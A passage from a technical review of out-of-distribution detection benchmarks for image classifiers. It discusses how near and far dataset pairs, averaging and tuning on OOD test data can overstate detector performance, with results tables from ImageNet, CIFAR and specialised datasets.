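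Progress has also been greater on far datasets than on near ones. ASH, the best post-hoc detector on ImageNet-1k in the OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, scores 2 points higher than MSP in near AUROC and more than 10 points higher in far AUROC. It wrongly orders 71% fewer pairs of in-distribution and OOD images than MSP on the far group, and 9% fewer on the near group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection is harder and that earlier researchers mainly designed and tested their methods on far datasets. Changes in training help a little more on the near group. ASH reaches a near AUROC of 82.2% when combined with AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image.

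The choice of ID data also affects scores. In the full-spectrum version of the ImageNet-1k test, which adds altered images of the same classes to the ID data, MSP's near AUROC drops from 76.0% to 60.8% and its far AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Both drops are larger than the one from switching the OOD data from far to near. Most detectors lose more than 10 points on the near group, apparently because they flag familiar objects in an unfamiliar style as OOD. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in groups, drops least, but it starts lower and ends at 66.2%.

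### Swapping CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 use the same two datasets, but the second pair is clearly harder. AUROC drops from 87.2% on the first pair to 78.5% on the second for MSP, and from 89.7% to 77.0% for KNN.

There are two plausible reasons. One is that the class overlap Winkens and colleagues measured is greater when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. The other is that CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. The OpenOOD networks classify 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 77% of CIFAR-100 test images. A CIFAR-100 network therefore assigns high uncertainty to many ID images too, which makes uncertainty a weaker sign that an image is OOD.

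Changing the ID dataset while keeping SVHN as the OOD dataset gives a rough idea of the effect of the harder classification task, since house numbers resemble neither CIFAR dataset. MSP falls by 13 points, from 91.5% with CIFAR-10 to 78.4% with CIFAR-100, which is more than the 9 points it loses in the swap. The harder task could therefore account for MSP's whole loss in the swap. KNN loses 9 points on SVHN and 13 in the swap, so the overlap between classes could explain some of its loss.

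The swap also changes which detector scores higher. KNN scores 2.5 points higher than MSP on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points lower on the reverse. If a paper reported only one direction, the direction it chose would determine which of the two methods looked better.

### OOD images from inside ImageNet

The widest range of scores so far comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026). Other ImageNet benchmarks take their OOD images from elsewhere, which may leave differences in style or source that a detector can exploit. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead looked for OOD images among the mislabelled images in the ImageNet-1k validation set. One is a photograph of a Denison barb, a small striped fish, that ImageNet labels "electric ray". The 1,000 classes don't include barbs or many of the other things that the original labellers mistook for an ImageNet class.

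Their starting point was ReImageNet, a recent project to relabel all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators had left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues had two trained annotators judge each of these images independently, using five kinds of evidence:

- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
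- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranks closest to the image
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators most often confused with the original label

An image counted as OOD only if the two annotators could name what it showed, the name was not one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and no object from any of those classes was visible. If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image stayed in the dataset only if all three agreed.

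This left 655 OOD images of 522 different things. More than half (358) are close relatives of the class in the original label, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. Another 962 images did show an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as outside ImageNet, 197 contained a valid ImageNet object. This shows how hard it is to confirm that an image is OOD when there are 1,000 classes to rule out.

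Rozumnyi and colleagues then compared the new dataset with 14 existing ones, using EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight supervised classifiers. For each dataset, they report the best result from 21 post-hoc detectors. FPR@95 is again the share of OOD images missed. Results for ten of the 15 datasets appear below.

| OOD dataset | Images | Best FPR@95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
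| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Species | 10,000 | 40.2% | 88.4% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The same classifier misses about one in 80 of the iNaturalist plants and about two in three of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. All of these figures are optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues reported whichever detector did best on each dataset, while someone deploying a detector has to choose one in advance.

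AUROC understates the difference between the last two rows. IN1k-OOD has a slightly lower AUROC than Fi-ImageNet-1k but far fewer misses.

EVA02-L may also have an advantage on some of the older datasets. Its pretraining included labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, so it had probably been trained on many of their classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k doesn't have this advantage. Its best FPR@95 ranges from 31.4% on the iNaturalist plants to 80.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, a narrower range than EVA02-L's but with the same two datasets at the ends. Fi-ImageNet-1k was the hardest dataset for all eight classifiers, by 7 to 18 points, and no combination of model and detector in the paper, including those with vision-language models, had an FPR@95 below 51% on it.

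With only 655 images, some of this could in principle be luck. The FPR@95 is an average of n yes-or-no outcomes, one for each OOD image, so if the true rate is p its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n images is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1/(2√n), or 1.95 percentage points for 655 images. The 95% margin of error is therefore at most about 3.9 points, while the gap to IN1k-OOD, the next hardest dataset, is 16.8 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues also checked the effect of sample size by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other datasets. The average over the subsets never differed from the full result by more than 0.13 points, and with EVA02-L individual subsets typically varied by less than 2 points.

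The dataset is large enough to show that it is harder than the others, but it is much less useful for ranking the best models. The lowest FPR@95 of any supervised classifier was 64.4%, only 0.6 points lower than that of EVA02-L, a difference of four images.

Apart from sampling error, the 65% is hard to interpret because the images come from the same collection process as the ID test set, and are OOD only because their true class is missing from the label list. The ImageNet training set presumably contains similar mistakes, so some classifiers probably learned from mislabelled images, such as those of barbs. Accepting such an image is still an error for the user, but it may result from the training labels rather than a weakness of the detector.

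The comparison also shows that the labels "near" and "far" don't always match how hard a dataset is. OpenOOD puts NINCO in the near group and Textures in the far group, but EVA02-L missed a smaller share of NINCO images (16.9%) than of Textures images (21.2%). Two of the other seven classifiers showed the same reversal, while NINCO was harder for the other five. Much of the reversal comes from Textures images that contain ImageNet objects. On a sample of 288 Textures images that NINCO's creators had cleared of such objects, EVA02-L's best FPR@95 was 9.7%, which made Textures easier than NINCO, as expected.

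### Does the best method stay the best?

If a harder pair lowered every method's score by the same amount, the choice of pair would matter little to someone choosing a method. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether this happens in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and paired each training dataset with seven OOD datasets. After they removed pairs of identical datasets and two pairs with shared classes, 16 pairs remained. They gave the detectors no OOD images for tuning.

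| Comparison by AUROC | Pairs won, full training data | Pairs won, 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better. This is true in the strict sense that none won on all 16 pairs, but with full training data the wins are less evenly spread than the paper's title suggests. A reader could fairly call Mahalanobis (MDS in OpenOOD) the favourite.

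The exceptions are more informative than the counts, because a count gives a win on an easy pair the same weight as a loss on a pair that resembles a real application. Mahalanobis lost to MSP on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 vs STL-10, a dataset with nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10. In both pairs, the two datasets contain photographs of similar objects. Six of its 14 wins came with SVHN as the ID dataset, where every method scored about 95% or more and the margins were at most 1.2 points. Some of the other wins came on resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues leave out of OpenOOD because visible artefacts make the images trivially easy to detect.

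Similarity doesn't fully explain these results. Mahalanobis beat MSP by 3 points on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, which is also a near pair. The hardest OOD dataset for the CIFAR-10 networks was CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. MSP's AUROC was 74.3% on CelebA and 86.7% on CIFAR-100. No CIFAR-10 class contains human faces, so few people would have predicted that faces would be harder to flag than the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-100.

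Tajwar and colleagues use two toy examples to explain why the ranking can reverse. Each has two classes of ID points in a plane, perfectly separated by a straight line, and one group of OOD points. In both examples, they compare MSP on a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point.

In the first example, the ID classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier becomes more confident the further a point lies from its decision boundary. If the boundary runs halfway between the clusters, the OOD points are about three times as far from it as either cluster is. The classifier is therefore more confident about the OOD points than about any ID point, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100% because the OOD points are far from all the training data.

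In the second example, the OOD points lie around (0, 0), between the classes and close to the boundary. MSP now gives them low confidence and reaches 100%. The distance score drops to 32.5%, which is worse than chance. Most ID points are spread around two wide rings, so an ID test point can be some distance from its nearest training point, while a few stray ID points lie right next to the OOD group.

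These examples prove that neither score can be best in every case, but they are weaker evidence about distance-based methods in general. The second example shows only that one way of measuring distance fails on one arrangement of points. In an appendix, Tajwar and colleagues replace the distance to the nearest training point with the average distance to all the training points of a class, and take the smallest of these averages. This raises the AUROC on the second example from 32.5% to 100%.

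The amount of training data can also reverse the ranking (right-hand column of the table). Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline to its covariance matrix, which describes how the network's features vary together and takes many examples to estimate well.

The larger OpenOOD v1.5 comparison shows the same instability. On three of its four standard benchmarks, the best post-hoc detector on the near group is not the best on the far group:

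| ID dataset | Best on near group | Best on far group |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KNN | ViM |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest logit | RMDS |
| ImageNet-200 | Temperature-scaled MSP | ASH |
| ImageNet-1k | ASH | ASH |

RMDS is a variant of MDS that subtracts a background distance common to all classes. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Changing the ID dataset affects scores even more. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, ASH is 13 points worse than MSP on the near group, but with ImageNet-1k it is the best detector in both groups.

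FOLD, from 2026, follows the same pattern. It scores an image by how sharply the energy, computed from the logits, curves as the network's last-layer features change. Because the last layer is linear, this curvature has a simple form. If p(c) is the predicted probability of class c and w_c is the vector of weights for that class, then

FOLD score = Σ p(c) ‖w_c‖² − ‖Σ p(c) w_c‖².

This is the variance of the class weight vectors under the predicted probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and large when the network divides the probability among classes with very different weight vectors. Park and colleagues divide the features by a power of their length before computing the variance, so that long feature vectors don't automatically produce confident predictions.

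On ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset, FOLD beats all 13 older detectors in the paper on both near datasets, but does not beat all 13 on any of the three far datasets. On ImageNet-1k, it comes first on SSB-hard and second to ASH on NINCO, and again does not come first on any far dataset. FOLD could therefore look like the best detector in a benchmark that used only near pairs, but not in one that used only far pairs.

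The leads on near-OOD data are small, however, at 0.2 and 0.5 points on ImageNet-200 and 0.9 on SSB-hard. They also depend on tuning, since Park and colleagues choose the power using OOD validation images. AutoFOLD, a version that chooses the power from ID data alone, lowers the AUROC on SSB-hard from 74.0% to 71.7%, just below MSP. AUROC varies far less between these detectors than between the datasets.

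Not every method's rank changes much with the dataset pair. RankOOD uses the order in which a network ranks all the classes, on the idea that an image of a cat should produce a typical second and third class as well as "cat" at the top. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, compared it with 34 other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class ImageNet dataset, under the OpenOOD protocol. Averaged over these benchmarks, it came second on the near groups and third on the far groups.

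The method ahead of it on the near groups, by average FPR@95, was outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about extra images. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this lead comes partly from the similarity between the extra training images and the test images. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure improves on MSP by 8 points on the near group, to 88.3%, but by less than 4 on the far group. Tiny ImageNet makes up half of the near group, and the extra images look much like it, although they come from ImageNet classes that it doesn't include.

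### Medical images, dog breeds and factory parts

Almost all of these results concern general datasets of everyday photographs. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, tested more specialised data, with OOD images from the same field as the training images. Their method, GCOS, creates artificial outliers during training by moving away from the centre of a class in directions where real features hardly vary. It moves just far enough that each outlier is more unusual than 95% to 99% of held-out ID data.

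The table gives the AUROC of four training methods that all use the energy score at test time. VOS samples artificial outliers from the tails of a normal distribution fitted to each class, and NCIS generates outlier images with a diffusion model.

| Training method | Recoloured digits | Unseen dog breeds | Defective factory parts | Other eye diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 69.7 |
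| VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 70.5 |
| NCIS | 96.7 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 75.3 |
| GCOS | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 79.2 |

In the last column, the classifier grades the severity of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the OOD images show other conditions, such as glaucoma. This test is close to the clinical case that motivates much of the research, and the best AUROC is 79%. Among the same four tests, VOS scores 11 points higher than ordinary training for dog breeds but 14 points lower for factory parts, so whether a method appears to help at all can depend on the dataset pair.

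Karzanov and Detyniecki call all four tests near-OOD, but not all of them involve new classes. The recoloured digits are the same digits, each in a colour that another digit had during training, so they count as shifted data in Mukhoti and colleagues' sense. The defective parts belong to the same product categories as the intact ones. Some of the tests also seem very small. For dog breeds, every FPR@95 from the four methods in the table is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 OOD images. By the same formula as for Fi-ImageNet-1k, 20 images give a standard error of up to 11 points, so the difference between 0% for GCOS and 5% for VOS is not meaningful.

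The OpenMIBOOD benchmark tested 24 post-hoc detectors on several kinds of medical image. It found that conclusions from benchmarks of everyday photographs did not hold for medical images.

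## Why do easy splits overstate detection performance?

A high AUROC on a far pair is usually correct for that pair, but it overstates detection performance when readers take it as evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar classes. The detector may only be responding to a difference in colour, style or source between the two datasets. Averaging over several pairs can hide this, and tuning on the test data can inflate the AUROC further.

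### Low-level shortcuts

Ahmed and Courville tested how well a method could do on the usual benchmarks without any information about objects. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, separately for each colour channel, and classed images as OOD if their pixels were unlikely under these mixtures. The table gives the average precision on five standard OOD datasets and on held-out CIFAR-10 classes. iSUN, like LSUN, consists of photographs of scenes.

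| OOD data, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset | Average precision of the pixel model |
|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| One held-out CIFAR-10 class (average of ten) | 11.2% |

Chance is again about 10% for the held-out classes, and about 50% in the other rows if the two test sets are similar in size. The pixel model compared very well with recently published detectors on every dataset except cropped LSUN. On the held-out classes, it was barely above chance, while MSP averaged 35%.

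Resizing artefacts probably explain part of the near-perfect scores, but the model also reached 96.8% on cropped Tiny ImageNet. It failed on cropped LSUN because most of those images are patches of nearly uniform colour, so their pixel values cluster in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range, where the mixture assigns high likelihood. For example, under a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, data with mean 0 and variance s² have an average log-likelihood of −0.92 − s²/2. This is −1.42 for the ID data and −1.04 for OOD data with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the OOD data look more typical. Ahmed and Courville also tried an even simpler score, the total strength of the edges in an image, which reached about 87.5% on cropped LSUN.

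These baselines show that a shortcut exists, but not that detectors built on classifiers use it. There is some evidence that low-level appearance also affects those detectors. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 40 detectors on seven benchmarks in which the OOD images contain artefacts. Surprisingly, subtle artefacts were typically easier to detect when they resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on, for instance in colour. Most detectors did significantly worse when the artefact looked different from that region. The researchers also swapped the colours of artefacts to rule out other differences between the images, and found that colour alone can make the same kind of artefact easier or harder to detect.

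Experiments that changed the training method support the same conclusion. Ahmed and Courville added a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, which they expected to produce features more closely tied to objects. MSP's average precision on held-out CIFAR-10 classes rose from 34.9% to 40.2%, and classification accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.8%. Masking part of each training image also raised accuracy slightly, to 96.3%, but average precision fell to 34.4%. That drop is within the variation between runs, so masking may not have harmed detection of new classes, but it did not improve it despite the higher accuracy.

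### Detecting a new style instead of a new class

To measure how much detectors depend on covariate shift, researchers need OOD images that differ from the ID data in class and in little else. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built such a dataset for ImageNet-1k. They took their images from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected and labelled them in the same way, and removed four groups of classes:

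- the 1,000 ID classes, along with every broader or narrower category (a "frozen dessert" may be ice cream, which is an ID class)
- all organisms, because the ImageNet hierarchy doesn't record, for example, that cattle are herbivores
- classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of an ID class, as a network that separates dogs from vehicles might treat a cat
- classes that people can't reliably tell from an ID class in photographs, such as violas and violins

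The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a six-hour review of individual images. The resulting dataset has about 31,800 images in 637 classes. Removing organisms makes the labels more reliable, but the dataset then can't test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar animal, even though animals make up a large part of ImageNet-1k.

The researchers compared ImageNet-OOD, which contains ordinary photographs of new classes, with ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets by each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1k image, measured in the features of a network trained without labels on other photographs. At the same distance, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R images better than ImageNet-OOD images.

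They also zoomed in on a single photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the ostrich, and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. MSP still scored the zoomed image as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD images. With ViM and ReAct, that share fell from over 99% to about 61%. One image is weak evidence, but it shows how a detector can react to a change that affects neither the class nor the prediction.

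A third test used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so the researchers argue that a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 50% on it. The detectors scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred ImageNet images as OOD and rated noisy ones as more in-distribution than the originals. The networks had learned nothing, so these shifts are direct evidence of a low-level shortcut in the detectors themselves.

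The next table shows how much newer detectors gain over MSP when covariate shift is small. Values are AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. Max-Cosine scores an image by the largest cosine similarity between its features and any class's weights. In the last column, the restyled ImageNet-R images count as ID because they show known classes.

| Detector | ImageNet-1k vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1k vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
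|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

ASH leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where the largest gain over MSP is 0.9 points. KNN, ReAct and Mahalanobis were 15 to 21 points worse than MSP there, though their settings came from the original papers and may not have suited all 13 networks.

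Even the largest logit's 0.7-point gain came from giving lower uncertainty to ImageNet images that the network had misclassified, not from detecting new classes better. When the researchers compared rankings image by image, the largest logit ranked the OOD images almost exactly as MSP did. Lower uncertainty on the misclassified images raises AUROC because they are ID, but a user who wants to catch errors would want their uncertainty to be higher. When misclassified images also count as images to reject, MSP scores 86.9% and the largest logit 84.1%.

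Every AUROC in the last column is below 50%, so the methods typically rank a restyled image of a known class as more out-of-distribution than an ordinary photograph of a new class. Some of these rankings are justified, since networks misclassify many restyled images. If only correctly classified images count as acceptable, the AUROC of MSP rises to 76.1% and that of ViM to 67.1%, but ReAct's rises only from 35.0% to 47.9%.

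Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that modern detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, while Long and colleagues found that semantic shift had the larger effect on AUROC. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups used different scales and there is no natural unit for comparing a change of class with a change of style. Long and colleagues also found that extreme styles made OOD images easier for several detectors to flag. Both results are therefore compatible with a large change of style inflating AUROC, and a mild one having a smaller effect that can lower it.

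It is hard to tell from a detector's score which kind of shift triggered it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores of several detectors on CIFAR-10 networks across different kinds of OOD data, including CIFAR images with small adversarial changes. The scores for each kind were clearly separate from the ID scores, so AUROC was high, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. A classifier used to identify the kind of shift from the scores was much less accurate.

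### Features that ignore the labels

Far pairs can also reward a method that has learned nothing about the classes. Some detectors avoid the cost of labelling by training the network on a substitute task, such as predicting the rotation of an image, and then measuring how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proved that under certain conditions such a method must fail. They write I(a; b) for the mutual information of two variables, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their theorem has four premises:

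- Each input x consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
- The answer to the substitute task, y₁, depends only on x₁.
- The class label, y₂, depends only on x₂.
- Training produces a representation z that keeps all the information needed for the substitute task and minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁), where β sets the value of useful information relative to the cost of storing it.

Therefore, I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0. The representation z contains no information about the classes, so no detector that uses it can tell known classes from new ones.

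Suppose every image shows one of eight shapes in one of four colours, all equally likely and independent. The colour carries 2 bits of information and the shape carries 3. A network trained to predict colour could store only the colour, with a loss of 2 − 2β, or both colour and shape, with a loss of 5 − 2β. Storing the shape adds 3 to the loss and doesn't help predict colour, so the best representation leaves it out.

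Now suppose six of the shapes are ID and the other two are OOD. Selecting training images by shape doesn't change the mix of colours, so it gives the network no indirect information about shape (the paper proves this step as a separate lemma). The ID and OOD images have the same mix of colours, so every score computed from the representation has the same distribution on both, and the AUROC is 50%. But if the OOD images came from another dataset, in colours that never appeared in training, the same representation could separate them perfectly, and a detector that can't distinguish any two shapes would get an AUROC of 100% on this far pair.

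Real features are rarely fully independent, and training doesn't guarantee perfect compression. For the intermediate case, the researchers use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for guessing a label from limited information. With seven equally likely labels, the minimum is about 86% with no information and 34% with one bit. A little information about the labels can therefore help considerably, but the inequality doesn't show how much a particular method retains.

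To find out, Yang, Yu and Desell tested "adjacent" OOD data. They randomly chose a quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD, trained on the rest, and repeated this with three different selections. This resembles the held-out-class pairs described earlier, but the classes in these datasets share nearly all their visual features. In one dataset, the classes are seven facial expressions, so the same face may appear in both the ID and the OOD data. The classes in the others are 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

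| Method | Class labels used in training | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | yes | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Contrastive training, nearest neighbours | no | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbours | no | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion model that fills in masked patches | no | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |

With CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, the contrastive method in the second row reaches 99.7% for faces, 98.1% for cars and 99.8% for food. On cars, its FPR@95 is 8% against CIFAR-10 and 94% against unseen car models. If the test used only the far pair, cars and CIFAR-10, the detector would look almost perfect even though it performs close to chance on unseen car models.

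On faces and cars, the labelled baseline's AUROC is 17 to 19 points higher than the contrastive method's, but it still performs poorly, with an FPR@95 of 88% to 89%. The results don't prove that the label-free features contain no information about the classes. The networks may have learned weak features because the images measured only 64 by 64 pixels and the car dataset has about 8,000 training images. When the researchers split CIFAR-10 in the same way, the contrastive method reached 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for MSP. They suggest that the contrastive method's training task suits those classes better and that the classes look less alike.

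Detection performance depends on how the training data relates to the labels. CLIPN, a detector built on a model pretrained on captioned images, scored 81.1% on cars and 84.9% on food with its best scoring rule for each, but only 58.7% on faces. The captions in its pretraining data often name car models and dishes correctly, whereas images with "angry" in the caption often show no face.

Label-free methods remain usable where adjacent inputs are unlikely or harmless. If a medical system only has to separate healthy from diseased patients, treating a new disease like a known one does no harm. A dataset of Second World War aircraft can be complete because nobody will build a new type, but a dataset of diseases compiled today can't include those that appear next year, which may look much like existing ones.

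### Averages over easy and hard data

Many papers summarise results on several OOD datasets in one number. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) shows how much that number can depend on which datasets are chosen. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and 150 OOD sets, the AUROC of a single detector, ODIN, ranged from about 57% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, and most of the OOD datasets in use would belong to their far group.

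The effect of the selection is easy to calculate. If a random OOD input comes from source k with probability w_k, the probability that it scores higher than a random ID input is

AUROC of the mixture = Σ w_k · AUROC_k.

The AUROC of a mixture is therefore the weighted mean of the separate AUROCs. FPR@95 is also a weighted mean if the threshold depends only on ID data. The next table applies this to an easy source with an AUROC of 99% and a hard one with 85%. In the two-normals example from the first section, these AUROCs correspond to FPR@95 values of 5% and 57%.

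| Mixture | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 96.2% | 15% |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 87.8% | 47% |

Both rows use the same detector, but it misses three times as many OOD inputs in the second. A reader who sees only the first row might conclude that it misses about one OOD input in seven, when it misses more than half of those from the hard source.

When OOD is the positive class, FPR@95 no longer equals the weighted mean of the separate rates, because the threshold changes with the mixture. In the first row, the detector has to reject about 23% of ID inputs to catch 95% of the mixed OOD inputs, although the weighted mean is still 15%.

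An average can also change which method comes first. Suppose that method A has an AUROC of 80% on near datasets and 99% on far ones, and method B has 85% and 96%. With two near and four far datasets, as in OpenOOD's CIFAR benchmarks, the averages are

A: (2 × 80 + 4 × 99)/6 = 92.7,

B: (2 × 85 + 4 × 96)/6 = 92.3.

A scores higher overall, although it is 5 points worse on the data that are harder to detect. With three datasets of each kind, B would score higher, by 90.5 to 89.5. A scores higher whenever far datasets make up more than five-eighths of the total.

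The same reversal occurs in OpenOOD v1.5. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, MSP outperforms ViM on the near group but trails it on the far group. ViM averages 79.5% over all six datasets and MSP 78.6%, but if the two groups had equal weight, MSP would lead by 79.0% to 78.3%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reporting the groups separately.

The right weighting depends on the images a system will mostly receive. Far data should count more if most of them are irrelevant, and near data should count more if most come from unfamiliar classes similar to the training classes. The number of datasets available in each group is not a good guide to how much weight that group should get.

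### Tuning on the OOD test data

Many detectors have settings to tune, such as how strongly ODIN rescales the logits and perturbs the input. Researchers who tune these settings on images from the OOD test set are using information that a deployed system wouldn't have. A far dataset may have a distinctive look, and settings tuned to that look can improve detection on that dataset even if they don't help with any other OOD data.

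Ahmed and Courville object to tuning ODIN separately for each OOD dataset and used one fixed setting throughout. With that setting, ODIN's average precision on held-out CIFAR-10 classes was 36.6%, less than 2 points above MSP's.

OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate validation data for tuning. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the OOD validation set has 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the OOD test data. For the ImageNet benchmarks, it has 1,763 images that Zhang and colleagues set aside from OpenImage-O. They also keep test classes out of the extra OOD images that some methods train on. For the CIFAR benchmarks, these images come from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the ID nor the OOD test classes. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training and test classes overlapped, which in their view turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

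Separate images don't remove every source of leakage. Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O also supply test images, so a setting could in principle adapt to the look of the whole dataset. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured this effect. They fitted a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, then fitted it on all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same test images. The difference in AUROC is the part of the result that depends on having seen that dataset.

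The table shows the average AUROC in percent over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The first row is a reference score that needs no tuning and compares an image's distance to the nearest class centre with the variance of its distances to all class centres.

| What the researchers fit with OOD data | ImageNet-1k, same / new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same / new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|
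| Nothing | 89.1 / 89.1 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 / 89.4 | 82.3 / 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1 / 90.2 | 85.2 / 80.4 |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.9 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting weights to all the features appears to raise the AUROC by almost 14 points, but on an OOD dataset not used in the fit, the same procedure does 6 points worse than no tuning. On ImageNet-1k, about a quarter of the apparent gain remains when the OOD dataset is new. Testing on new images from the same OOD dataset doesn't reveal the problem, because a direction in feature space that identifies a dataset works equally well on the images used for fitting and the images held out.

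Lee and Kang followed OpenOOD's usual practice of choosing a single constant on the designated validation set, and they found no inflation on either benchmark. Tuning one number this way seems safe, at least for the score they tested, but fitting many weights requires a test on a dataset from a different source.

A more radical remedy is to tune without real OOD data. Researchers have used random noise or slightly altered ID images instead. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that these substitutes have settings of their own, such as the strength of the alteration. People often choose these settings with real OOD data from a benchmark, so the tuning still depends on such data.

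### Far pairs as a minimum check

Far pairs are still useful despite these objections. A deployed system may well receive images unrelated to its task, and a detector that accepts them is unsafe however well it scores on near data. If these are the only out-of-distribution inputs a system will receive, a far pair is the more relevant test. The NINCO dataset comes with simple synthetic images as "unit tests" for a similar purpose.

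Some published methods fail this check. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm averages 57.6% AUROC over OpenOOD's far group. OpenGAN, which trains a generative network on the classifier's features, averages 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three training runs. RankFeat reaches only 53.9% on the far group for ImageNet-1k.

Common scores can also fail when the task changes. Zhang and colleagues applied three of them to a network that estimates a person's age from a face photograph. The OOD data were textures and scenes, which a person could distinguish from faces at a glance. MSP had an AUROC of 58.4% on textures and 39.7% on scenes, and the energy score had 45.3% and 63.7%.

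Doing well with one ID dataset also doesn't mean a method will do well with another. GradNorm is close to chance on the far group for CIFAR-10 but reaches 90.3% on the far group for ImageNet-1k.

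## Do Bayesian neural networks detect similar OOD data?

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data about equally well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps them all and weights each one by Bayes' rule:

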